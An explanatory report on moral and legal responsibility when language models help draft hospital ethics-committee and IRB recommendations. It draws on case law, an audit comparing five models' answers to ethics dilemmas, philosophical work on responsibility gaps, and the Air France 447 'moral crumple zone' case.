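# Who Answers for Ethics Recommendations Shaped by Language Models

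## How ethics recommendations are made and where language models enter

Hospitals and research institutions have permanent committees for moral questions that no professional should settle alone. A hospital ethics committee advises on patient care, such as whether to stop life support for someone who can no longer speak. An institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in most countries outside the United States, reviews studies on human participants before they begin. An ethics recommendation is the advice or determination that such a committee, or a consultant working for it, gives on what people should do in a particular case or study.

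Committee members, consultants and clinicians can now put the same questions to a large language model and receive an analysis or a finished draft within seconds. Such a model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. Several parties then share in producing the recommendation: the people who prompted the model and approved the result, the institution that let them, and the vendor that supplies the model or the product built on it. If the recommendation is wrong, each can blame another. Part of this problem is much older than language models, because blame already applied to ethics committees in an unusual way.

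### Advice and binding decisions

Fear of lawsuits helped to create the American hospital ethics committee. In 1976 doctors refused to disconnect Karen Ann Quinlan from life support without assurances that county prosecutors could not sue them or her family, as the MPL Association's *Hospital Ethics Committees Challenged Post Dobbs* recounts. The New Jersey Supreme Court suggested that committees, rather than courts, should generally review such decisions. According to a survey of the law by the health lawyer Thaddeus Pope (2011) in *Legal Briefing*, a handful of states later required committees by statute, and in 1992 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, began to require a "mechanism" for handling ethical issues. Setting up a committee was the most common response.

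Rules on membership usually lack detail. New York's are the most detailed that Pope found, requiring at least five people, including a physician, a registered nurse and someone with no governance, employment or contractual tie to the hospital. Ethics consultants do much of the work on individual cases. They read the chart, talk to staff and family and write a note, but they do not always recommend a course of action. *Who am I to Say?* (2026), which argues for training consultants to give directive counsel, describes them as now mostly negotiating conflicts and setting aside their own moral judgements. A language model asked for a recommendation will normally give one, so using models may change what a consult contains as well as who writes it.

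Ethics committees' recommendations vary in how binding they are. Pope classifies committees by whether a clinician must consult them and whether the clinician must then follow their advice, a scheme John Robertson devised in 1984. Both were traditionally optional, and still are for most hospital committees. In Maryland, a clinician who thinks an incapacitated patient's instructions conflict with accepted standards of care must consult the committee but need not follow its advice. In New York nursing homes, a surrogate (the person who decides on a patient's behalf) may refuse most life-sustaining treatment only if the committee or a court finds that the decision meets the statutory standards. Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia and Tennessee, as Pope described their law in 2011, let the committee itself act as surrogate when a patient has no available family or close friend. He adds that officially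 optional advice can be mandatory in practice.

Texas gives its committees a particularly large role in treatment disputes. When an attending physician refuses to honour a directive or a treatment decision made for a patient who cannot communicate, the Texas Health and Safety Code requires an ethics or medical committee to review the refusal. If the committee sides with the physician, the hospital must try to transfer the patient, and treatment may eventually stop over the family's objection.

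Research on human participants cannot start without an IRB's approval, as *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) explains in proposing language models for IRBs. The board checks that a study complies with the law, has a sound design, keeps its risks in proportion to its benefits and obtains consent without pressure. It also sorts studies by risk, sending some to the full board and treating others as exempt or fit for expedited review. Because its approval is always binding, a mistaken approval is the board's own act. A hospital committee's mistake usually reaches the patient through someone else's decision, which makes it a little easier for everyone involved to deny responsibility.

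### Who answered before language models

This report distinguishes four terms that people often use interchangeably. *Responsibility* for an act or outcome means that one can fittingly be praised or blamed for it. *Accountability* means having to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences if the explanation fails. *Answerability* is the part of accountability that requires being able to give one's own reasons. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay or face sanctions for harm, and it can exist without moral blame.

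In practice, being able to give reasons for a decision, being legally liable for it and suffering consequences for it don't always go together. Sister Margaret McBride sat on the ethics committee of a Catholic hospital in Phoenix and in 2009 approved an abortion to save a woman with pulmonary hypertension. She could give her reasons and no court was involved, but her bishop excommunicated her.

In ordinary cases the treating clinician was the first to be held responsible, because a physician who is free to reject advice is responsible for accepting it. Pope notes that physicians are not automatically liable for going against a committee, but its agreement helps to show that they acted properly and its disagreement can suggest that they did not. Some statutes also give legal protection to physicians who follow a committee's recommendation. In Maryland, a physician who follows the committee's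 recommendation for resolving a disagreement between surrogates of equal rank is protected from claims based on lack of consent.

Institutions have also had to answer for ethics decisions, sometimes because they relied too heavily on their committees. In 2004 Seattle Children's Hospital decided that a hysterectomy and other interventions on Ashley, a severely disabled six-year-old, were ethically permissible, and surgeons performed them. Washington courts had already ruled that sterilising a developmentally disabled person requires a court's approval, but nobody sought it, largely because the people involved thought the ethics committee's review was enough. The hospital later settled with the state's disability advocates and agreed, among other things, to put such advocates on the committee. In Montreal, parents who had agreed to stop their newborn daughter's treatment sued for $3.5 million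 after a committee met without them and decided to continue it. They argued that the committee never told them it had no power to decide.

Committee members have had strong legal protection. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Immunity for Committee Members* (2019) shields a member of a hospital's medical committee who acts "without malice and in the reasonable belief" that the facts known to that member warrant the recommendation. This test was written in 1989 and does not address a member who knows the case only from a machine's summary. New York protects members who act reasonably and in good faith, and Pope lists similar provisions in Florida, Maryland, Georgia and elsewhere. Texas also limits what a family learns about who judged its case. During a dispute meeting, the family is entitled to each participating member's first name, last initial and title, and afterwards to a written explanation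 of the decision.

Ethics committee members are rarely sued. After winning the right to refuse her feeding tube, Elizabeth Bouvia sued Los Angeles County in 1986 for $10 million over force-feeding. She also named the 14 members of the bioethics committee that had approved the force-feeding in the suit, *Bouvia v. Glenchur*. Most later suits concerned futility disputes, in which doctors want to stop treatment that a family wants to continue. Of the four classic futility cases in Pope's survey, one ended in a jury verdict for the providers, a court dismissed the federal claim in another, and two settled, presumably for money.

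It is still uncertain whether an ethics committee member owes the patient a legal duty. Pope's later note, *When the Surrogate Sues the Ethics Committee* (2023), gives the usual analysis, which is that a formal consult creates a treatment relationship and so allows a malpractice claim, while an informal conversation does not. Reading the chart, writing in it, learning the details and meeting the family are all signs of a formal consult. In a California case, Elizabeth Alexander, who was dying of pancreatic cancer, had a directive asking for every measure to prolong her life. A committee of physicians at Scripps Memorial Hospital reviewed her records, observed her condition and advised against advanced life support, and her family later sued its members along with the hospital. The court held that the members had no physician-patient relationship with her and owed her no duty of care, according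 to the law firm Horvitz & Levy's summary, *Hospital ethics committee entitled to immunity* (2026). The California Court of Appeal's opinion, *Alexander v. Scripps Memorial Hospital La Jolla* (2018), affirms the judgment in part and reverses it in part. The Scripps committee did several of the things on Pope's list, so the two positions are hard to reconcile, and a consultant in another state cannot assume that courts there would rule as California's did.

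Even before language models, the people who shaped the advice rarely faced consequences for it. But they did owe an explanation, and they could give one because the reasoning was theirs.

### From training to the bedside

In a hypothetical case, a patient on a ventilator cannot communicate, and the hospital knows of no surrogate. The ethics consultant uses a language model to draft a recommendation to withdraw ventilation. Five committee members approve it. The physician withdraws ventilation and the patient dies. A relative then comes forward and shows that the patient had wanted treatment.

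The committee's legal role here would depend on the state. In Texas, when there is no guardian or listed relative to consult, a second physician must agree with the attending physician's decision. The second physician must either have no part in the patient's treatment or represent an ethics or medical committee. The decision must also be based on what the patient would want, if anyone knows. According to Pope, the five members could have been the patient's surrogate in Tennessee. This example assumes a hospital where they only advise.

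Well before the patient is admitted, the developer trains a general model on an enormous body of text, then trains it further so that it gives some kinds of answer more often than others. Any tendency the model has to approve or refuse comes largely from this stage, which nobody at the hospital observes.

Next, the vendor or the hospital sets up the product. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe the usual methods. Fine-tuning trains the model further on specialised documents. With retrieval, software searches a library of policies and past decisions and gives the model the relevant passages. Standing instructions shape every reply. A library containing only cases in which the hospital withdrew treatment, or an instruction always to reach a clear conclusion, would bias the drafts without anyone having taken a position on a particular patient.

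The consultant then writes the case summary and the prompt, and in the invented case the mistake happens at this step. The consultant types that the patient has no known relatives and no known wishes, which describes how far the hospital has searched. In the model's reply, this easily becomes a premise about the patient, and the result is a well-organised argument based on an absence of evidence. Benjamin Krohmal, who directs an ethics centre at a Washington hospital, says in *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) that talking to patients, their representatives and the clinical team very often resolves a disagreement or turns up a new fact that leads to a different answer. Models have improved greatly since then, but a better model would still have had only the consultant's summary to work from.

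The consultant edits the model's output into a draft, and a reader cannot easily tell which sentences came from the model and which from the consultant. The committee discusses the draft, somebody signs it, and the physician acts on it. Someone could catch the error at any of these steps by asking who looked for relatives and how, but people who receive a finished analysis are often slow to ask.

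### The proposal for IRBs, and the clinician who skips the committee

Research boards have a more developed plan for using models than hospital committees do. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite familiar complaints that IRBs are understaffed, slow, and inconsistent in how they treat near-identical studies, partly because they keep no searchable record of past decisions. They propose building a model for each board. Engineers would fine-tune it first on general IRB law and literature, then on the institution's own policies, minutes and decision letters, and connect it to a searchable store of those documents. Staff would test it against the board's past decisions before using it on live studies.

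The board could then use it in four ways:

- **Screening.** The model checks incoming applications for missing information and possible ethical or legal problems, and suggests whether a study is exempt, expedited or a matter for the full board.
- **Preliminary review.** It writes a report that summarises the study, cites precedents and gives a tentative assessment of risks and benefits, from which the human reviewers start.
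- **Consistency checking.** It compares a decision the board is about to make with earlier ones and with policy, and flags departures so that the board can justify or reconsider them.
- **Decision support.** Members question it during deliberation, and it retrieves guidelines, precedents or literature.

These uses involve different amounts of moral judgement. Spotting a missing consent form is clerical. Drafting a tentative assessment of risks and benefits is most of an IRB's work, even if members can still change the draft. A suggested "exempt" label can determine whether the full board reviews the study at all.

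Porsdam Mann and colleagues insist that people make the final determinations, and they name over-reliance as a danger. Their remedy includes regular audits that compare the model's output with the board's final decision and use the differences as training data. This comparison works only while members think for themselves. If they begin to adopt the model's draft unchanged, the differences will shrink and the model will look more accurate in the audit. Brian Earp, a co-author of the proposal, raises the question of accountability in Kusterbeck (2025), *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*: if the AI misses something important, "who is ultimately responsible?" His co-author Joel Seah adds that a physician has the training to question a diagnostic tool, while IRB members, who may be scientists, lawyers, clergy or lay people, often have no formal ethics training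 to help them question a moral argument.

A clinician can also bypass the committee. Craig Klugman, a bioethicist who serves on a Chicago hospital's committee, worried in 2024 that staff would ask a chatbot instead of requesting a consult, partly because an algorithm is easier to ignore than a colleague who has written in the chart. He informally tried a few cases on a version of Google's Gemini that is now long out of date. Its answers recommended an ethics consult every time and became less certain as the cases became more detailed. The legal risk of skipping a consult is clearer. Pope describes two suits, in Maryland and Texas, in which plaintiffs called a hospital negligent for failing to consult its ethics committee. Both cases ended on other grounds, but he thinks the argument becomes stronger as laws give committees more definite roles. A clinician who asked a chatbot instead would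 have no committee to share the decision with, and perhaps no note showing that anyone had considered the matter.

### How much of this is happening

There is little evidence of actual use. In the most direct statement on the question, Seah said in November 2025 that IRBs were not using generative AI to support their reviews, though some were becoming more open to it. The body that accredits IRBs had just held a webinar on the subject, and Seah expected commercial boards to adopt it first because they have the money to build such systems. This is one informed observer's report, now a year old, and it would not cover a board member who pastes a protocol into a chatbot at home.

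Applicants to IRBs were already using models too. Thomas Harter, who chairs a board in the American Midwest, told Kusterbeck that some of the protocols it received had plainly come from AI, and the board now asks applicants about AI use. Harter also described a circle of trust that predates AI, in which the investigator does not worry much about a study's ethics because the board will catch errors, while the board relies on the investigator for sound science. If models both draft applications and screen them, the people in that circle would read less of the material themselves.

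Much of the remaining literature reports tests. ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* summarises a trial of three AI platforms on ten IRB case studies. The platforms identified violations and conflicts of interest well enough that the investigators recommended using them under human oversight. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* describes a Japanese pilot of ChatGPT for the step before formal review. The researchers ran it because human reviews were uneven, with some saying little more than "no issues". The tools already available look weaker than those tested. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* cites a preliminary count of 42 AI applications for preparing IRB submissions. Only four had any task-specific training, and one of those was trained on a single consent form.

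Even less is known about how often language models are used in hospital ethics advice. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* describes AI ethics consultants as still in development, but expects them to tempt administrators of rural and underfunded hospitals, since a licence costs less than a trained consultant. The nearest usage figure comes from another field. In *Current practices and perceptions of ChatGPT in gynecologic oncology*, 17.1% of respondents had used ChatGPT to prepare for tumour boards or to help with clinical decisions. Some of those decisions surely raised moral questions, but the survey did not cover this. No published survey appears to count how many ethics committees draft with a model, and without a duty to disclose, the institutions themselves may not know.

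### Choosing a model

A hospital that adopts a language model for ethics advice has to choose which one, and the choice affects the advice. For *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short dilemmas from clinical practice, technology, research ethics and public health. Each described a proposed action and required a yes-or-no answer. They gave every dilemma three times to each of five models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model from Meta that anyone can download.

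Llama-3-8B answered "yes" least often (16.7%) and DeepSeek-R1 most often (44.4%). The other three models fell between 38.9% and 42.4%, and after correction for multiple comparisons, only the differences between Llama and the other models were statistically significant. Mitsuyama and colleagues also compared the models' majority answers in pairs, using the 59 dilemmas that all five had answered (Claude refused one every time). The paired answers agreed in 79.0% of comparisons.

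That figure flatters the models, because two respondents who both tend to say no will often agree by accident. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. About 36% of the majority answers were "yes". Two models answering "yes" at random at that rate would both say yes about 13% of the time (0.36 × 0.36) and both say no about 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64), so they would agree about 54% of the time. The published kappa for the five models is 0.55, which means their agreement was a little over half of the way from 54% to 100%. This is usually read as moderate agreement.

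Llama accounted for only part of the disagreement, as the lone dissenter in 13 of the 27 dilemmas on which the models split. In the other 14, nearly a quarter of all the dilemmas compared, the four larger models differed among themselves. Agreement was lowest on research ethics, at 60.0% with a kappa of 0.18, though this rests on nine dilemmas and the uncertainty is wide. In two of the seven unanimous refusals that the investigators examined, the models gave materially different reasons for refusing.

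A consultant who checks a model's answer by rerunning the prompt will usually get the same leaning again. Claude and Llama gave identical answers in all three runs of every dilemma they answered, and even the least stable model, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 85% of them. The consultant would have to ask a second model or a person to find out that another answer was available.

Human advisers also vary. Kusterbeck reported that 95 ethics consultants and educators named 451 different works when researchers asked which references they relied on. But five committee members with different leanings can argue with each other, while a licensed model has the same leanings in every case the hospital gives it.

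The audit has limits as a guide to practice. The dilemmas had a median length of 18 words, no trained ethicist helped write them, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier. The most important limit is that Mitsuyama and colleagues set no correct answers. A "yes" endorsed whatever action the dilemma proposed, which might be good or terrible, so a low rate of "yes" answers doesn't show that a model was cautious in the right cases. A hospital therefore can't use the figures to determine which model gives better advice. Whoever chose the model in the ventilation case also chose its tendency to approve or refuse, probably without knowing what that tendency was, and before anyone had met the patient.

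## Whether anyone is responsible when a model shapes the advice

A relative who learns how the hospital decided to withdraw ventilation will want to know who is to blame. Philosophers usually hold people responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), knowing enough may include knowing what one is doing, why it matters morally, what could follow from it and what else one could do. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, which traces both conditions to Aristotle, adds that losing control through recklessness or staying ignorant through negligence is no excuse. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term *benighting act* for an act that leaves someone ignorant later, such as throwing away an instruction booklet unread.

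### Control and knowledge in the ventilation case

The consultant had the most control over the recommendation, having chosen to use the model, written the case summary and edited the draft. The consultant did not know that a relative existed, so blame depends on whether that ignorance was innocent. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that people are to blame for failing to check something only if they realised at the time that skipping the check was wrong. On this view, a busy consultant who never thought to check would not be to blame. Most people who do harm through ignorance would also be blameless, because the same condition applies to every earlier lapse that explains the present one. Critics think it is enough that the consultant could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and a hospital reviewing the case would almost certainly agree.

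Each of the five committee members could have voted no or asked who had looked for relatives. They knew the case only through the draft, but they were partly to blame for their ignorance, because that question is an obvious one when a patient has no surrogate. The physician had the final say over the ventilator and some reason to think the committee had already checked. That is a better excuse than the members have, but a poor one if the physician knew how little the hospital had searched.

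The people who trained the model strongly influenced how it answers in general but had no influence on this patient's care. Whether they knew enough to be responsible depends on how specific their foresight had to be. Some philosophers require a belief that this exact kind of event might follow, while others require only a belief that someone might come to harm. Developers of a product for ethics advice almost certainly expect that users will sometimes leave out a decisive fact, and they can decide whether the product prompts users for it.

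The model itself is unlikely to be responsible. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* gives the usual reasons: an AI system does not understand moral norms, act consciously or assume responsibility, so a clinician's accountability cannot pass to it.

So far nobody needs a new theory of responsibility, because several people could have caught the error and didn't. In a harder case, the outcome is the same but nobody was careless. Suppose the hospital searched properly for a week, the consultant described the search accurately and the members asked about it. But the model, because of its training, tends to treat a failed search as conclusive, and its draft gave little weight to the chance that a relative might still appear. The members followed the draft's argument and saw nothing wrong with it, though they would have waited another fortnight if they had reasoned from scratch. Nobody at the hospital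 knew of the model's tendency, and nobody at the vendor had thought to look for it. If a model ever contributes to a harm for which no one is responsible, it will probably be in a hidden-leaning case like this one.

### Many hands, barriers and gaps

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to say who is morally responsible for the result. To judge responsibility, Thompson asked what each official had contributed and could have known, rather than simply blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

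The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts that it massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and one operator had learned to ignore the machine's cryptic error messages. Many people could have acted differently, but their lapses might not have killed anyone if they had not coincided.

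In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum lists the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating software *bugs* as nobody's fault, using *the computer as a scapegoat*, and *ownership without liability*, in which a company keeps its rights over the software but avoids liability for the harm it causes. Today, a vendor can call an invented fact a "hallucination", as though nobody had caused it, and a committee member can tell a family that the system recommended withdrawing treatment. These barriers are excuses and arrangements that people have made and could change, and someone is usually still responsible.

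Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a machine's operating manual normally transfers control from its maker to its user. If the machine does what the manual specifies, the user answers for the consequences, and if it does not, the maker does. A machine that changes its own rules as it learns fits neither case. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no user chose it. In such cases, Matthias wrote, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. He concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

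These problems would look different to the relative. With many hands, there are too many partly responsible people to sort out. Nissenbaum's barriers allow responsible people to avoid answering. Matthias's account is the only one on which there might be no responsible person to find.

His argument fits language models imperfectly. A licensed model usually stays the same between updates and does not learn from each patient as the lift learns from its passengers. Its answers are still hard to predict, because they come from training rather than explicit programming. Matthias also considered having a human expert verify every output, but dismissed the idea in a footnote because the cancer-detection system he was discussing was meant for places that had no expert. Most hospitals that ask for ethics advice do have human reviewers on the committee. In the hidden-leaning case, the members kept full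 control over the recommendation. They did not know about the model's tendency, but they could at least have known that models have tendencies.

### Whether the gap exists and whether it matters

The philosopher Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap at all. John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

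1. Either the harm traces back to people or it does not.
2. If it does, those people are responsible, and there is no gap.
3. If it does not, and a machine cannot be a fitting target of blame, then it makes no sense to demand that someone be responsible, so nothing is missing.

The third premise is the weak one. Maximilian Kiener remarks in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that nobody speaks of a responsibility gap when a planet moves. But people do expect someone to answer for what a new technology does. The relative in the hidden-leaning case would expect this too, with good reason, because a hospital chose to introduce the model.

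Alberto Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, reports a further argument from defenders of Tigard's view, that doctors answer for their own judgement even though it is often opaque to them, for instance because of implicit bias. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, object that this begs the question by assuming that the opacity already present in medicine is acceptable. Giubilini's more limited conclusion seems right. The claim that there is no gap holds only if responsibility means having to explain oneself, with or without blame. The committee in the hidden-leaning case plainly has to explain itself, but it is much less clear that its members deserve blame, however observers might assign it.

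Kiener has proposed two answers of his own. In 2022 he argued that people can voluntarily make themselves responsible for something by declaring that they are, and that those who are suitably placed can use this power to fill the gap when AI causes harm. The strongest objection, as Kiener acknowledges, is that a declaration cannot create responsibility out of nothing. For example, a passer-by who told the relative "I hereby make myself responsible" would not become responsible.

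His 2024 argument avoids this difficulty by finding responsibility that already exists:

1. People must answer for a harm if they caused it, or helped to cause it, and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. They need not be at fault.
2. Many of the people who build, test, regulate and use an AI system help to cause the harm it does.
3. All of them have obligations to guard against such harm.
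4. So when AI causes harm, many people must answer for it.

The first premise draws on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A driver who dismissed this as bad luck would show contempt for the child's parents. He owes them an account, even if he can only say that he took care and failed. The problem is then that too many people are answerable. Nobody can question all of them, and singling out a few would be arbitrary. Volunteering therefore has a more modest role, because others can fairly question a person who steps forward, for instance by signing the recommendation.

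The argument also deals with an excuse available to committee members. If three votes out of five are enough, each member who joined a unanimous vote can truthfully say that the recommendation would have passed without their vote. Kiener, following Zimmerman, holds that a person's responsibility does not shrink as more people contribute, so the mere presence of other contributors excuses nobody.

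Some philosophers reject Kiener's first premise. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks the lorry driver has nothing to answer for, since the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. Ethics advice raises a more serious objection. Kiener allows the answer to be short and unsophisticated, and for a blameless driver "I did my best" may be enough. But the relative wants to know why it was right to withdraw ventilation, and a dozen people could each give an honest account of their own part without any of them being able to explain that.

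Danaher replies that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He begins with *tragic choices*, in which meeting one obligation means failing another, and the failure leaves lasting moral regret. His leading example is the allocation of ventilators early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the sort of question ethics committees exist to consider. People cope with such choices by pretending they are not tragic, by handing them to somebody else, or by accepting responsibility and living with the result. Each approach has drawbacks, and handing the choice to another person mostly moves the distress to that person. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to one can reduce the total burden, as long as nobody then traces responsibility back to the people who delegated.

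Ezio Di Nucci would object that managers who hand an allocation to a machine remain as responsible for it as if they had decided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be justified even when the resulting choice is painful, as when two farmers take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator. But an arbitrator can explain the ruling. Danaher accepts that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable to a transparent one for tragic choices. This is hard to accept in a hospital, where the family of the patient who did not get the ventilator would have lost the most and would learn little about why. Danaher would also delegate only choices that really are tragic, and only to systems that people have grounds to consider reliable. The ventilation case was probably not tragic, because the patient's wishes would have settled it, and there is very little to measure the reliability of ethics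 advice against.

### Advice that later events seldom test

If a diagnostic model misses a skin cancer, the mistake will eventually become apparent, so people can measure the model's accuracy over thousands of cases. Giubilini points out that a doctor facing a complaint could cite this figure to show that the tool was better at diagnosis than the doctor was.

An ethics consultant has no such figure. If a committee advises withdrawing treatment and the patient dies, the death does not show whether the advice was right. If it advises continuing and the patient lives for months in discomfort, the people who disagreed beforehand will usually still disagree. The relative's evidence in the ventilation case is a rare exception, but it only refutes a premise about what the patient wanted. It doesn't help decide what the hospital should do for someone whose wishes really are unknown.

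The closest thing to an accuracy score for ethics advice is agreement with ethicists. Some proposed programs learn from cases that a consensus of clinical ethicists has labelled permissible or problematic. A high score would show that a program agrees with those ethicists, who may all be wrong. Much of the value of ethics advice therefore lies in its reasons, and someone has to be able to defend those reasons to the family and the staff.

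### Reasons from somewhere else

A committee may not be able to defend reasons it took from a model. The closest philosophical debate concerns *moral testimony*, which means believing that something is right or wrong because somebody else said so. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that people should generally not rely on it, even when the other person is trustworthy. Someone who takes a friend's word that eating meat is wrong may come to know that it is wrong without understanding why. For Hills, understanding consists of abilities such as following an explanation, putting it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion when the facts change. People need these abilities to act for the right reasons and to justify themselves to others.

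Paulina Sliwa replied in 2012 that there is nothing generally wrong with relying on moral advice. People who suspect that self-interest or inexperience is distorting their judgement are sensible to ask someone with better judgement, and they can act well by following that person's advice.

Sliwa is persuasive about individuals who have to act. A nurse who follows a good ethicist's advice at three in the morning has done nothing wrong. But a committee's job includes giving other people a justification, and the abilities Hills describes capture fairly well what that takes. On Hills's account, borrowing an argument seems to be no obstacle in itself, and hardly any committee member invented the principle of respect for autonomy. If members can restate the model's argument, say which facts would overturn it and apply it to a slightly different patient, they can answer for it as their own. In the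 ventilation case, asking what would overturn the argument would have led straight to the search for relatives. Perhaps not every member has to be able to do all this alone, since lay members have always relied on the ethicist at the table, but someone at the table does.

A model still differs from a textbook and from a human expert. A textbook supplies general principles, and its readers have to work out what they imply for the patient, which gives them some reasons of their own. A human expert applies the principles for the committee, but the family can question the expert afterwards, and the expert shares the responsibility. A language model also applies the principles to the patient, but then no person has made that judgement. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes a similar situation in personal advice, where users feel that they have consulted someone although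 nobody answers for the advice. Its account of how models work is dated in places, but this point does not depend on it. A committee that takes an argument about a patient from a colleague can leave the colleague to answer for some of it, but if the argument comes from a model, the committee has to answer for all of it.

### Whether staff could explain the advice or overrule it

In *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, Jeffrey Byrnes and Michael Robinson raise two objections to using AI in place of an ethics consultant. They mainly have in mind programs that learn from labelled cases and return a verdict.

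Byrnes and Robinson's first objection is that staff could not explain a program's advice. One of them had advised on a 17-year-old, HIV-positive since birth, who began refusing his antiretroviral drugs. The ethicist explained to the nurses that forcing a single life-saving dose on a patient can be justified, but that these drugs would have to be forced on him twice a day indefinitely, and that he would get the long-term benefit only if he cooperated. The nurses could repeat this to his family and to colleagues. If the advice had come from a program, they would have learned at most that autonomy outweighed the medical benefit, which Byrnes and Robinson compare to explaining that a football team won because it scored more points.

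A language model can easily write the missing explanation, as Byrnes and Robinson anticipate. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean section because he wants to play golf, then searches Google for respectable reasons. The reasons he finds may be good, but they are not why he recommended the operation. In their view, a language model's explanation of another program's verdict would be the same kind of rationalisation.

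This is a strong reply to the arrangement they describe, in which one program decides and another explains. When a single model writes both the recommendation and the reasons, the two may be more closely connected, though nobody can tell from the text alone whether the stated reasons produced the recommendation. This matters less for the relative than it seems, because the committee owes the explanation and has to say why it recommended withdrawal. The golf story is a better warning to committee members than to programmers. If members approve the draft because it looks thorough and the agenda is long, and later recite its arguments to the relative, they are in the obstetrician's position, because those arguments, even if excellent, were not their reasons.

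The second objection is a dilemma about authority. Byrnes and Robinson argue that if staff may ignore the advice, they will follow it only when they already agree with it, so there is little point in asking. If they must follow it, nobody can stop a mistaken recommendation, even one caused by a typing error. A hospital could employ ethicists to check the advice, but it would lose the saving that made the program attractive.

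Advice from human ethicists is usually optional too, but people still find it useful. Byrnes and Robinson say this is because an ethicist gives reasons, which staff feel some pressure to answer, and can respond to their replies and learn from them.

Advice that clinicians are free to ignore can still be useful if the model states its reasons. A nurse who wanted to force the drugs on the 17-year-old might change her mind, without being ordered to, after reading that this would have to happen twice a day indefinitely. But a model's reasons put less pressure on a clinician than a colleague's would, because a clinician who dislikes the model's answer can ask for the best case for the opposite view and get it in seconds. A model can ask follow-up questions, but the person answering them is often the same clinician who left something out the first time.

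Stated reasons do much less to make advice safe when it is binding. Byrnes and Robinson observe that the more authority a hospital gives the advice, the less its staff can depart from it. This also affects how much responsibility staff should bear for carrying it out, because they have less control. Well-written reasons may even make matters worse, since staff will hesitate to overrule an argument they cannot fault, whatever the policy allows. The danger is greatest in hospitals without an ethicist. Matthias's footnote applies there after all, because the hospital uses the machine for lack of a human expert. If such a hospital makes the model's advice binding, the administrators who wrote that policy have more control over the outcome than the clinicians who carry out the advice.

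## Moral crumple zones: how blame reaches the nearest human

Administrators may have more control over a model's advice than the clinicians who carry it out, but the clinicians are the people a family meets. These clinicians can become moral crumple zones, a term the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses in *Moral Crumple Zones* for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over how it behaved. The term comes from the part of a car that folds up in a collision to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the person operating it.

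Matthias asked whether anyone is responsible for what a learning machine does, while Elish describes how people behave when responsibility is spread out or unclear. They often blame the operator. Her claims are mainly about public perceptions, as they appear in news coverage and official reports, and only indirectly about law.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed. The autopilot could not work without those readings, so it disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode in which the computer no longer prevented the pilots from stalling it. One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled back on the stick and raised the nose. When a stall warning sounded, he should have lowered the nose, but he kept trying to climb. Four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors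 froze, the plane hit the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died.

The pilots made a serious mistake, and Elish does not deny it. But other people had determined much of what the pilots could see and do. Airbus knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Its designers had built two control sticks that gave no physical feedback, so one pilot could push forward while the other pulled back without either noticing. The stall warning was misleading at the critical moment. It stopped when the nose was extremely high, because the computer treated the readings as invalid, and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose and the readings became valid. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft and had little practice flying them by hand.

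American news outlets focused on the crew. A CNN report that Elish quotes described pilots who did not know how to react, and mentioned the known sensor problem only in its second half. Regulation encouraged this focus. A US federal rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. An autopilot can meet that standard even when it leaves an unpractised crew with a confusing emergency, and then the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

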